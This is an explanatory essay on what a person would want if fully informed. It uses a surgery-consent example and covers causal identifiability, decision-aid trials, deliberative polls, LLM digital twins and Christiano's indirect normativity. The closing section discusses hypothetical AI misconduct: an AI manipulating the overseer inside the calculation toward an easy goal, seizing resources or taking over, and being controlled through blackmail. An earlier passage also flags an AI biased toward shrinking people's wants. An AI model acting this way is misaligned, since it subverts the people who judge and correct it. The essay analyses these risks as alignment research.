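Defenders of informed wants have replied to Rosati on two other grounds. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the charge that such accounts tie people to their current motives and so can't say what kind of person to become. Beaulieu argues that a person's ideals are among her motives. Sarch (2011) rejects the premise that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it, and finds that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds.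 If Sarch is right, the person without empathy might be better off with it even though nothing in her responds to the idea. But a definition of what she would *want* gains little from that reply, because it allows something to be good for her even if it has no connection to what she wants.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't form informed preferences about some choices for a more ordinary reason. Some experiences teach a person something she could learn only by having them, and also change what she cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child. A person can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't give it a value. By the time she can, she is no longer quite the person who had to choose. If living with stiff fingers is like this for a violinist, the interviews can't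 fully inform Ana. She would have to live with stiff fingers to be fully informed, and that would also change what she cares about.

One reply is that Ana can rely on other people's experience, since thousands of patients, some of them musicians, have been through it. Paul answers that deciding by statistics means setting aside one's own view of what one's life will be like. That matters to someone who wants to make the choice her own. It matters less for a definition of volition, because someone other than Ana can compute it, and a modeller with good data on similar patients might predict her later W better than she could. Transformative knowledge may also be less exclusive than it seems. Robertson recalls the philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggesting that perhaps only raising a child can show someone that it is valuable, and sympathizes but considers this, strictly speaking, false.

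The change in values remains a problem. Even with a perfect forecast that Ana's W will go from 120 to 48, we would still have to choose which number to use. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels while leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. That favours using the 48 to judge life with the complication, but judging life without it would require a weight from an Ana who had never been through it. The paper also concludes that we should stop assuming that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for her. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes instead that people decide by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. As the 97% shows, the decision then depends mostly on the weights.

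### Formal limits on change

A modeller who accepts some change in the person, but not too much, might look for a limit that doesn't require judging which changes are good. There are three obvious candidates, but each can allow unacceptable changes and rule out acceptable ones.

The simplest limit is a maximum *distance* between the actual self and the informed one. Bernard Williams remarked, in a passage that Sušnik discusses, that problems like the conditional fallacy can arise whenever that distance is above zero. June Ku's definition of a person's values includes a related device, a weight for "agential identity". Suppose that information may lower Ana's W by at most a fraction d. The probability that she has surgery is then 25% / (1 − d), up to a maximum of 62.5% when d is 0.6. A limit of 10% gives about 28%, and a limit of 50% gives 50%. The modeller can get any answer from 25% to 62.5%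 by choosing d, and no fact about Ana determines which d is right.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it matters. Losing her dread of hospitals would lower Ana's W from 120 to 40, a fall of two-thirds. The combined effects of the interviews, which include no longer missing music, would lower it by 60%. A limit of 65% would therefore forbid her from losing the dread, which she wants, but allow her to stop missing music, which she might well resist.

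Requiring *endorsement* by the earlier self gets that pair right. Shemmer defends a condition of this kind, under which the informed self may give only advice that the actual self could in principle reasonably accept. The actual self needn't be able to follow the justification, provided that someone she has good reason to trust could. In Shemmer's example, the informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and wants the actual self to convert too. The condition rules out this advice because converting would be unreasonable from the actual self's standpoint. Shemmer considers this the only coherent and determinate version of Railton's view, but argues that it doesn't match our ordinary ideas of well-being.

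Endorsement fails when the earlier self's judgement depends on the fault that idealization is meant to correct, as when Ana trusts only her sister, who thinks the risk is tiny. The person without empathy may see no point in acquiring it. The modeller could inform Ana before asking whether she endorses the change, but then the self who approves has already changed. Her answer may also depend on the wording, since she might reject "you will stop caring about music" and accept "you will find that you can be happy without playing", although both describe the same interviews.

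The third proposal is to move in *small steps* and have the person approve each one. This resembles how people ordinarily grow, and at each step the approver knows nearly as much as the self she is approving. But a person can approve every step without her original self approving the end result. If each step multiplies Ana's W by 0.9 and she never minds losing a tenth, nine steps bring it below the 0.4 of the interviews, and 22 bring it below a tenth of its original value. After the first step, the earlier steps have already changed the self who approves, and the original Ana might be horrified by the result.

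Small steps can also stop too early. Treatment might make Ana's dread worse for a few weeks before it fades, so that her W rises from 120 to 140 before falling to 40. If she has to approve every stage as an improvement, she never gets past the first. And some people, like Ms. Introvert, can't take even one step without changing. Requiring the original Ana to approve the final result as well would prevent the drift, but her current understanding would again limit what she could approve.

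All three limits ignore what caused the change, and the cause seems to separate good cases from bad ones. Ana's W can fall because she learned that patients play again, because she recovered from a childhood fright, or because a skilled interviewer wore her down. W might fall by the same amount in each case, and her approval of each step might be the same too. A causal model can represent the difference, since a nested counterfactual can let W respond along one path and hold it at its old value along another. Somebody still has to decide which paths are legitimate, which means judging what counts as a good reason to change one's mind. That judgement is safest when made by someone with no stake in the answer, which may rule out an AI system whose task gets easier when people want less.

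## Estimating the counterfactual from choices, experiments and simulations

Once we decide what information Ana gets and which of her values may change, every possible Ana has a definite volition. We worked out the real Ana's volition using equations invented for the example. A surgeon has no such equations and must estimate a patient's volition from what patients do.

A randomized trial seems the best way to do this. Suppose researchers take a large group of patients like Ana, tell a random half the true complication rate, and count how many in each half choose surgery. Suppose too that the group is large enough that chance plays no part, nobody drops out, and everyone who hears the rate believes it. Among patients who weren't told the rate, 50% choose surgery, compared with 12.5% of those who were.

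Ana consented without being told the rate, and nobody was in both halves of the trial, so the trial doesn't show what she would have chosen if told. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The trial identifies the average effect of telling patients the rate, but not Ana's informed choice.

### Why a larger trial would not help

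Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general result behind this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They sort causal questions into three layers: seeing (observations), doing (interventions) and imagining (counterfactuals).

In one example, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everybody, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. The drug looks good in the first comparison because it goes mostly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease. The second comparison doesn't show whether doctors are choosing the right patients. To find that out, we need to know what the drug would have done to the patients who didn't take it. It would have saved only about 2% of those who died and killed about 90% of those who survived. So the doctors were mostly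 right to withhold it from these patients, although no experiment could have produced these two figures.

The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer every question at the next layer. Here "almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

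Two patients can illustrate the step from doing to imagining. In one version, Fay has the operation whether or not she is told the rate, and Gus refuses it either way. In another, Fay has it only if she isn't told, and Gus only if he is. In both versions, exactly one of them has surgery, whether both are told or neither is. If nothing measurable distinguishes Fays from Guses, a trial with a million of each would find 50% having surgery in both the told and untold halves under either version, even though the information changes nobody's decision in the first and everybody's in the second.

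Bareinboim and colleagues mention an exception, a model in which one variable always copies another, so experiments are enough to answer every question about it. Similarly, if every uninformed patient consented, Ana's consent would not distinguish her from anyone else, and the trial's figure for informed patients would also be the right probability for her. Otherwise, the theorem still allows questions about individuals to be answered, but only with some knowledge of the equations in addition to experimental results.

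### One causal graph with two answers

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour fits many sets of wants, met the same problem in a blog post, *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*. His graph has two variables, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and an arrow from A to B. Whether A is 0 or 1, B equals A 75% of the time. Suppose we observe that A and B are both 0. What would B have been if A had been 1?

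It depends on how the 75% comes about. B could follow only four rules: copy A, reverse A, always be 0, or always be 1. Armstrong describes two mixtures of these rules.

- B copies A with a probability of 75% and reverses it with a probability of 25%. Since B was 0 when A was 0, B must be copying, so it would certainly have been 1.
- B copies A with a probability of 50%, is always 0 with a probability of 25%, and is always 1 with a probability of 25%. B could now have been 0 because it was copying or because it is always 0. Copying is twice as likely, so the probability that B would have been 1 is 2/3.

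Both mixtures have the same graph and give the same results in any experiment that sets A. Mixtures between them give every answer from 2/3 to 1.

A reply to the post points to Pearl's solution, which puts all the uncertainty into background factors, as Ana's model does with W. The counterfactual then has a definite answer. But the reply adds that the probabilities of A and B generally aren't enough to tell which such model is true. A modeller therefore still needs a reason to believe the equations.

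### What the trial implies about Ana

Even without the equations, the trial rules out many answers. Let s be the share of patients who would choose surgery whether told or not. The trial's two figures then fix the other shares:

| Choice if not told | Choice if told | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|
| surgery | surgery | s |
| surgery | no surgery | 50% − s |
| no surgery | surgery | 12.5% − s |
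| no surgery | no surgery | 37.5% + s |

No share can be negative, so s lies between 0% and 12.5%. Ana consented without being told, so she is in one of the first two rows, which together contain half of all patients. The probability that she would still choose surgery if told is therefore s/50%, which is between 0% and 25%.

We can get a single number by assuming that information never turns anyone towards surgery, which statisticians call a *monotonicity* assumption. The third row is then empty, so s is 12.5% and the probability is exactly 25%. That matches the earlier calculation because monotonicity holds in Ana's model, where a higher complication rate can only increase the harm a patient expects.

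With real patients, monotonicity could fail. Some may suspect that the leaflet leaves out a rate much worse than 20%, and would choose surgery only after a surgeon reassured them by telling them the real one. If 5% of all patients are like this, s is 7.5% and the probability for Ana falls to 15%. If everyone who chose surgery after hearing the rate is like this, it falls to zero. The trial's results would be the same in each case. The 25% for Ana is therefore the highest probability the trial allows, and if monotonicity fails, it can only be too high.

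Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose that half of them have had an operation before. In that group, 80% choose surgery when not told and 25% choose it when told. In the other group, 20% choose it when not told and none choose it when told. The averages are still 50% and 12.5%. If Ana has had an operation before, at least 5% of her group would choose surgery either way (80% + 25% − 100%), and at most 25% would. Dividing by the 80% who choose surgery when not told puts her probability between about 6% and 31%. If she has never had an operation, her probability is zero, even without assuming monotonicity.

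Some decisions don't depend on the missing number. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) classifies arrested people by whether they would commit a new crime if released and whether they would commit one if a judge demanded cash bail. This also produces four types, and nobody can observe which type a person belongs to. But its method can still evaluate a policy if the policy's value is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of only one of the decisions. The same is true for a hospital that only wants to schedule the right number of operations, but not for one that wants to know how many patients consented only because they were misinformed, since that number depends on pairs of choices by the same person.

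### Informed, but with her uninformed values

It is even harder to estimate what Ana would choose on the reading that holds values fixed, under do(I = 1, W = W₀). Researchers can observe the choices of informed patients, but an informed patient has the values she would have had uninformed only if the information did not change them.

Suppose that patients worry about complications either a lot or a little, and that researchers have some way to set the level of worry. They run perfect experiments and find three things:

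- Half of uninformed patients worry a little.
- If researchers inform everybody and set worry to low, half choose surgery.
- If researchers inform everybody and set worry to high, nobody chooses surgery.

Half of patients naturally worry a little, and half would choose surgery if informed and made calm. The share who would choose surgery if informed but left with the worry they would have had uninformed depends on how much these two groups overlap. It is 25% if patients who naturally worry a little respond like everyone else when informed and made calm. But a bold temperament might both reduce people's worry and make them readier to take a known risk. The share is 50% if the two groups are the same people and 0% if they don't overlap.

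These experiments therefore don't identify even the population average, whereas the simple trial did identify the average effect of informing people. The usual remedy is to assume *cross-world independence*, which here means that a patient's worry in the world where she is uninformed is unrelated to how she would choose, at each level of worry, in the world where she is informed. No experiment can test this independence directly, so someone who prefers to hold values fixed for philosophical reasons has to accept a result that rests more heavily on assumptions. (Bareinboim and colleagues show that any nested counterfactual can be rewritten in terms of ordinary counterfactuals in several worlds, so nesting adds no fourth layer.)

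### Trials of patient decision aids

Researchers have run many trials like the one imagined for Ana. Some patients get usual care, and others get a *decision aid*, a pamphlet, video or website that sets out the options, gives evidence about their benefits and harms, and helps people work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical research network Cochrane, covers 209 of these trials, with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

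Decision aids clearly inform people. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* found that they raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100 and made people almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. More importantly for volition, people with decision aids were 75% more likely (95% confidence interval 44% to 113%) to make a choice that was informed and matched their values. The review rates the evidence for this result as only moderately certain because few of the trials measured it (21, with 9,377 participants).

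This is good evidence that uninformed choices often differ from what people's own values support. It is weaker evidence about how often, since a patient can count as a failure on such a measure merely because she knows too little, even if she would have chosen the same thing after learning more. Decision aids also both inform people and encourage them to think about their values, so a trial that compares a decision aid with usual care can't separate the effect of B from that of W. Usual care may also include general information, so the comparison group may not be wholly uninformed.

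People who used decision aids regretted their decisions about as much as people who didn't. This doesn't show that uninformed patients chose what they really wanted, because a patient who never learns the true complication rate, and doesn't suffer the complication, has no reason to regret her choice.

Decision support has a small average effect on whether people choose surgery. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) combined 58 trials with 14,981 adults. Those who received support chose invasive treatment 0.97 times as often as those who didn't (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.04), though the effect varied with the type of surgery. An earlier version of the Cochrane review (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017) found that decision aids led fewer people to choose major elective surgery.

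Information could still matter to patients like Ana, because an average effect close to zero is compatible with almost nobody changing their mind and with almost everybody doing so. Suppose that 50% of patients choose an operation without support and 48.5% choose it with support, a ratio of 0.97. The share who would choose it either way could be anything from 0 to 48.5% of all patients, so the probability that an unsupported patient who consented would still consent with support lies between 0% and 97%. Monotonicity, the assumption that support moves patients' choices in only one direction, would narrow this to 97%. It is least plausible where some patients overestimate the risks and others underestimate them, because correct information then moves people in both directions.

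### Informed electorates

Political scientists have asked what voters would want if they knew more. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels compared actual votes in six American presidential elections with those he would expect from a fully informed electorate. To simulate the informed votes, he estimated how votes varied with characteristics such as age, income and education among well-informed people, then assigned each voter the vote probability of a well-informed person with the same characteristics. By his estimates, incumbents did almost five percentage points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Scott Althaus later applied a similar method to opinions on policy and also found differences between actual and simulated informed opinion.

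Patients who look up the complication rate may be more anxious than those who don't. Bartels's comparison has the same weakness wherever people who follow politics differ in other ways from people of the same age, income and education who don't. Even without such differences, his method replaces each voter with an average informed voter of the same type. The result is equivalent to the 12.5% for a generic patient, and it ignores what the voter's own choice reveals about her values.

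*Deliberative polls* actually inform people. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had time and resources to consider an issue properly. Organizers survey the sample, give it balanced briefings and time for discussion, then repeat the survey. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially and participants measurably gain knowledge. On complicated policy questions, opposing sides can also move closer together.

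A large American example was America in One Room, which brought together 526 registered voters in 2019. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) uses its results on five questions about supporters of the opposing party, such as whether those supporters know enough and think clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, hostility fell by an average of 0.21 points overall, 0.37 among Republicans and 0.07 among Democrats.

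In 2017, South Korea held a poll on whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for people who took a side. At first, 57.0% wanted to resume construction. That rose to 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2% after a three-day discussion session.

Discussion may have changed individuals' minds even though the last two figures show almost no net change. If the same people took a side both times, anything from 0.1% to 81.5% of them could have switched. Tracking each participant's answers over time could narrow this range, but the organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys. A poll that tracks individuals comes much closer to measuring a person's volition than a trial with separate groups. But it still measures the effect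 of everything that happened, including the experts' manner, the moderators and the presence of strangers who may be watching for consistency.

### Asking the same person twice

In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015), Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky used a more controlled version of this method to study light bulbs. In their online experiment, people chose between energy-saving and traditional bulbs at a range of relative prices. Some then learned how much the two kinds cost to run, while others read something unrelated, and everyone chose again. On average, the information raised the amount people were willing to pay for the energy-saving bulbs. In a second experiment, in shops, information had no clear effect on what customers bought. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs might make people better off, but that ignorance and inattention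 alone didn't justify banning traditional ones.

Among these studies, the online experiment comes closest to the definition of volition in Ana's model. The researchers treat the informed choice as the better guide to what is good for the buyer, and they observe the same buyer before and after she is informed. If Ana first consents and then declines when she hears the true rate, we seem to have observed both her uninformed and her informed choice, which a trial can only show in different people.

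We have seen Ana's choices at two different times. To treat the first as what she would have chosen at the second time if uninformed, we have to assume that she would otherwise have stuck to it. The group that reads something unrelated helps to test this. If 10% of them change their answers anyway, some of the people who change after hearing the rate would have changed without it, but the comparison doesn't show which ones. Asking first can also hide the information's effect, because Ana may stand by the consent she gave aloud to avoid looking foolish. A group that makes only the second choice could show whether asking people first affects the average result.

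These assumptions are weaker than monotonicity or cross-world independence, and researchers can partly check them. Acting on what Ana said after being told is also much easier to justify than acting on a calculation of what she would have said. Estimates matter most when nobody can ask her because she is unconscious, there isn't time, or someone is making thousands of small decisions on her behalf.

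### Relatives who predict a patient's wishes

Hospitals already face this problem when patients can no longer speak for themselves, and doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that tested such predictions. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and asked the relatives, or whoever else would decide for them, to guess the answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. They were no better when the patient had chosen the decision-maker or had discussed their wishes with that person beforehand.

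Random guessing would be right half the time on yes-or-no questions, and always guessing the most popular answer would do better, so 68% is not impressive for people who may have known the patient for decades. Bioethicists have responded by proposing statistical predictors. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested that a language model trained on a patient's writings and past decisions might predict that patient's wishes better than relatives do.

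These studies measure how well someone can predict what a patient *says* she wants now. Most of the patients were answering questions about illnesses they had never had, and some of their answers would probably have changed if they had known more. If Ana said yes to surgery while still believing the 5% figure, a relative who correctly foresaw that she would refuse after hearing the true rate would be scored as wrong. To test whether relatives can predict volition, researchers would have to collect their predictions first, then inform the patients and compare the predictions with what the patients chose.

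### Language models that simulate a named person

Several research groups now build *digital twins*, language models that answer questions as a particular person would. They usually give the model a long interview or a record of the person's earlier answers, then test it on answers they held back.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarizes work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who used interviews with real people to simulate them. They divided each simulation's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks apart, so a score of 1 means the simulation predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do. On a standard social survey, the simulations scored 0.83 with interviews alone and 0.86 with interviews and survey answers, but a model given only demographic facts such as age and sex already scored 0.74. On economic games, in which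 people make choices instead of reporting opinions, the simulations scored 0.66.

The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic digital twins built from it were right 71.7% of the time, or about 88% as often as people matched their own earlier answers. They reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. In a newer test, reported in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model given a person's full survey record got 57% of held-out answers exactly right. Replacing the record with a summary that the system had learned to write for each task raised this to 62%.

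High accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned about the individual. In Ana's model, 75% of the patients who consented at 5% would refuse if informed, so a program that predicts refusal for everyone is right 75% of the time without having learned anything about Ana. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem in tests of personality prediction. Many models had low average error because their predictions stayed close to what is typical of people, and only a few combinations of model and trait showed convincing signs of prediction for individuals. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that introduced Twin-2K-500, reports something similar from experiments in 19 areas. Its twins captured some of the relative differences between people but were poor at predicting individuals precisely, and giving them richer descriptions of a person skewed their answers in a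 progressive direction.

People can also find it hard to predict where a digital twin will go wrong. In a survey for *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people estimated the results of five experiments, once for human participants and once for their digital twins. Their average estimates were compatible with the actual human results in all five experiments, but with the actual twin results in only two. A surgeon's judgment that a twin's answer looks reasonable would therefore be a poor check on it.

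### Simulated people who receive information

For volition, the important test of a model is whether it can predict how people respond to information. In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026), Olav Laudy explains why predicting ordinary answers well isn't enough. Suppose a simulation produces two choices for Ana, one informed and one uninformed. We can compare the simulated uninformed choices with those of real uninformed patients, but a match gives us more reason to trust the informed choices only if the simulation is about as accurate in both conditions. Laudy considers this most plausible when the conditions are similar and the simulation works in the same way for both. He recommends checking each condition separately wherever data exist for both, and checking that the simulation gives similar results for two conditions known to have the same effect.

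Wali and Tayyab's study shows how badly the assumption can fail. They gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the demographic details of all 526 voters from America in One Room, and gave three other language models those of a sample of 100. They asked each model for each voter's opinions, supplied balanced briefings and asked again. These were the average changes in hostility towards the other party:

| | Change on a scale from 0 to 10 |
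|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's simulated voters had plausible opinions before the briefings, but afterwards they became more hostile, whereas the real voters became less hostile. In simulations with three other models, hostility fell five to seven times as much as it had among the real voters, and with DeepSeek V3 it hardly changed. Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Hostility in the GPT-5.1 and Gemini simulations then fell by 0.75, more than three times as much as it had at the real event, and relevant information can't have caused that fall.

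This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. They had 13 facts about each person and read only the briefings, whereas the real voters also met and talked. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

Jang and colleagues tested six models, including some from 2026, against the Shin-Kori poll. They built 498 simulated citizens from the records of real survey respondents, chosen to match the panel. Before receiving any information, 29% to 89% of the simulated citizens wanted to resume construction, depending on the model, compared with 57% of the panel. Reading both sides' arguments lowered support for resuming construction in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, while the panel's support rose slightly. After simulated discussion, a majority of the simulated citizens in every model favored halting construction, which the real panel rejected.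 The results were similar when each simulated citizen talked only to itself.

The researchers tested whether information about how the real poll ended had skewed the models' answers. When they gave the plant a fictional name, no model's results came more than two points closer to the panel's. They also gave each simulated citizen its real counterpart's answers from the first survey. This brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mostly because the simulated citizens kept to the side they had been assigned. A model that predicts that nobody changes their mind would also have come close to the panel's figures.

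Here too the models were given only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Jang and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better with stronger settings. Still, a twin of Ana with the same flaws would be dangerous, because it could describe her present opinions fairly well but wrongly predict which way learning the complication rate would sway her.

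None of these studies tests whether a model can predict what a particular person chose after being informed. The Twin-2K-500 tests measure how well models predict held-out survey answers and reproduce experiments on groups. Jang and colleagues could compare only the overall distribution of opinions, because the individual answers to the later Shin-Kori surveys are not public. Wali and Tayyab had each voter's answers from before and after, but they compare average shifts. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by predicting how 301 individual smokers would rate particular messages, but a smoker can rate a message as highly effective and still go on smoking.

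A suitable test would resemble the light-bulb experiment. Researchers would record people's choices and a good deal about their values, use the model to predict what each person would choose once informed, and only then inform them and ask again. The model would have to beat two simple baselines. One predicts that nobody changes their mind, and the other predicts the majority choice among similar people who have been informed. For patients like Ana, the second baseline is right 75% of the time. Scoring the predictions separately for people who switched and people who didn't would show whether the model can predict whose choices the information will change.

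Even if a model passed, that would justify trusting it only for the reading on which values may change. Laudy's simulations can also be used to estimate a mixed case, such as what Ana would choose if she were informed but had the worry she would have had uninformed. He warns that this requires the simulation to have learned the actual causal steps from information to values to choice, an extremely demanding condition for a language model trained on records of what people said and did. Researchers can test some of the steps separately, but they can't check the combined answer because no patient can ever report that choice.

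## Two definitions that start from a model of the brain

Language models learn about Ana from what she has said and done. Suppose researchers could instead scan her brain and obtain an exact model of how it turns what she senses into what she does. Two proposed goals for an AI system start from such a model. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, published one in 2012, and June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, published the other in 2019. Neither proposal is meant to be practical. Christiano and Ku set aside the difficulty of estimating what a person would want and asked whether anyone could then define it exactly.

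### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano calls his approach *indirect normativity*, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) makes this precise with a construction in four parts.

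1. *The person, H.* Researchers record detailed data about one person's brain. H is the simplest mathematical model that fits the data.
2. *The computer, T.* T is an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. The programming language Python would do, if it ran with no memory limit.
3. *The interaction.* H senses only what T presents, and T receives whatever H types. The person can take as long as they like, run any program and create copies of themselves to help.
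4. *The output, U.* At the end the person returns a number between 0 and 1. The AI tries to make this number as high as possible.

Nobody has to build T or run H. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical blog post, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but extremely hard to compute. The AI would reason about U without calculating it, as a mathematician reasons about such a number.

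The AI can sensibly try to raise U, even though the definition already fixes that number, because the person can use T to simulate worlds like ours, with the AI in them, and return a high number if the AI behaves well there. U therefore depends on what the AI's program does, and the AI picks the action that would make U highest if its program picked that action wherever it runs. Christiano had in mind *updateless decision theory*, under which agents choose in roughly this way. The dependence isn't causal in Pearl's sense, since nothing the AI does in our world can change the result of a calculation. To represent it in a causal model, the modeller would have to add a variable for the program's output, with arrows to both the AI's action and U.

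The rest of the construction fits Pearl's three steps well. Fitting H to the brain data is abduction, because it pins down the background factors that make this person different from others. The action step replaces the equation for what the person senses. In ordinary life, the sensory input s at time t comes from the person's surroundings. Under the definition it is

s(t) = T(everything the person has typed before t)

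and every equation inside the brain stays as it was. Prediction means working out what the person finally returns.

So the intervention gives the person new surroundings and resources rather than new beliefs. If Ana were H, she would have to discover the 20% complication rate herself instead of having her belief set to it, perhaps by simulating thousands of operations on patients like her. She could also simulate years of living with the complication. Her verdict would be about the real Ana, who has no such computer, so the construction is a version of the advisor reading and avoids the conditional fallacy in the same way. It also doesn't limit how much her experiences at the computer can change her values.

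Christiano didn't consider this an adequate way to control an AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. When he presented it on the forum LessWrong, he added that a precise proposal lets people make precise objections, and people did raise such objections.

### Finding one person in the data

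A lot depends on the phrase "the simplest model that fits the data". *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described how choosing a model this way could go wrong. If the universe is deterministic and its laws are short, the best description of a person's behaviour may amount to a description of the whole universe and tell us nothing about the person alone. We couldn't use such a model here, because we can replace the equation for Ana's senses only if the model represents her senses separately. A similar problem arises if a far more powerful agent is simulating her. The model might then match her past behaviour only because the simulator chose to reproduce that behaviour, and the model might behave differently once we connected it to T.

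Another worry is that minds are fragile, so a slightly inaccurate model of a person might behave nothing like them. In a comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano replied that this fragility makes people easier to specify, because if small errors in a model lead to bad predictions, observations of the person will quickly rule that model out. This is a good answer for errors that show up in the recorded data, but less reassuring for errors that would appear only in conditions nobody has recorded, such as a thousand years at an unlimited computer. Laudy's warning about digital twins applies here too.

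A modeller might also leave things out on purpose. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes people less generous and less able to think clearly. That is a reason to omit it from H, but our own experience of hunger may be part of why we care about people who are starving, and H might lose that concern without it. The post also lists other choices that look technical but could change the verdict, including the age at which the simulation starts, the surroundings and how long it runs. The criticism is fair, though most definitions of volition involve such choices, and Christiano's construction at least makes them easy to see.

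### A very long time alone

One reader imagined being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question. After ten years, the prisoner might be resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making an extremely pleasant place to work. They would also create a community of colleagues from copies of themselves or simulations of other people.

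This solves the loneliness but creates new difficulties. The person could start by designing an attractive companion, move on to stimulating their own pleasure directly, and put off the question forever. They would also have to organize a whole society of simulated people while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. One reader thought this far too hard for a single person. Since the person has to create their surroundings from nothing, early decisions would also affect who they became and so what they decided later. The order in which Ana heard two complication rates changed how likely she was to have surgery. At T she would make a great many choices about what to learn next, and a trivial difference at the start might lead to a different verdict.

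Christiano himself raised another difficulty, which is that anyone who found an infinitely powerful computer on their desk would soon realize their situation was hypothetical. He expected that he would then change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

That becomes dangerous if the person's values are partly selfish. The real Ana wants to keep playing the violin with her own fingers. The simulated Ana has the same desire, but by "my fingers" she means simulated ones. She might return a high number only if the AI looked after *her*, and the real Ana would get nothing. Christiano could tell the person to assume they are the real one, as Liz Harman suggested for idealized advisors, but the definition counts whatever they return, even if they ignore the instruction.

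The construction can also fail to produce a number, because the person might accidentally start a program that never stops. Christiano noted that T could interrupt any program after, say, a million years. But he didn't want a permanent limit, because the person might eventually need to run much longer programs, and there is no general way to tell a long program from an endless one.

### Whether an AI could work with the definition

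An AI pursuing U would have to act long before it knew what U was. Christiano hoped this would be safe because we can already tell, for example, that U would probably be low if the AI tortured people. An AI that could reason as well as we do should be able to tell too.

A reader responded by replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the original. The new definition specifies H through an exhaustive search for the data that produces this code, so H and U are the same as before. We would still know that U disapproves of torture, because we know that H is a person. An AI that had only the formula and couldn't break the code couldn't work this out. So our ability to reason about U doesn't show that an AI could. Even with the original data, an early AI might lack the computing power to get from a brain scan to a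 usable model of a person.

Christiano replied that the AI could learn from people, who are good at predicting one another, or ask them. The reader doubted that the AI would know what to ask, since nobody can formalize "torture". This objection looks less serious now than in 2012, because current language models can describe much of what people object to. But the AI would still have to recognize that the formula describes a person before it could apply what it had learned about people.

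Other readers worried that the AI might consume everything within reach to calculate U. One of them thought this unlikely, because an AI clever enough to infer that it should take over the world could probably also infer that it shouldn't destroy the world in the process.

Another danger is that the AI might influence the person at the computer. It can't send messages into a calculation, but the person may think about the AI or simulate it, so its behaviour can affect what they conclude. The AI might exploit this to get the person to settle on a goal that is easy to achieve. One suggested safeguard was for the person to ignore the AI until they had finished. Christiano thought they would have to consider it eventually, because they control the AI by judging its conduct. By then they would understand much more, and they could watch the AI reasoning about them before choosing a number.

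*An argument against indirect normativity* mentions a further objection and reports that Christiano agreed it was serious. It withholds the details because the forum had banned the subject, but the replies concern blackmail, by which an outside agent might take control of an AI that nobody had designed to resist threats. A person who used T to simulate powerful agents could also be exposed to threats. Another reader argued that the people inside the calculation could notice any problem we can, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they were ready, though this would help only if they noticed the problem in time.

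### Why Christiano changed his approach

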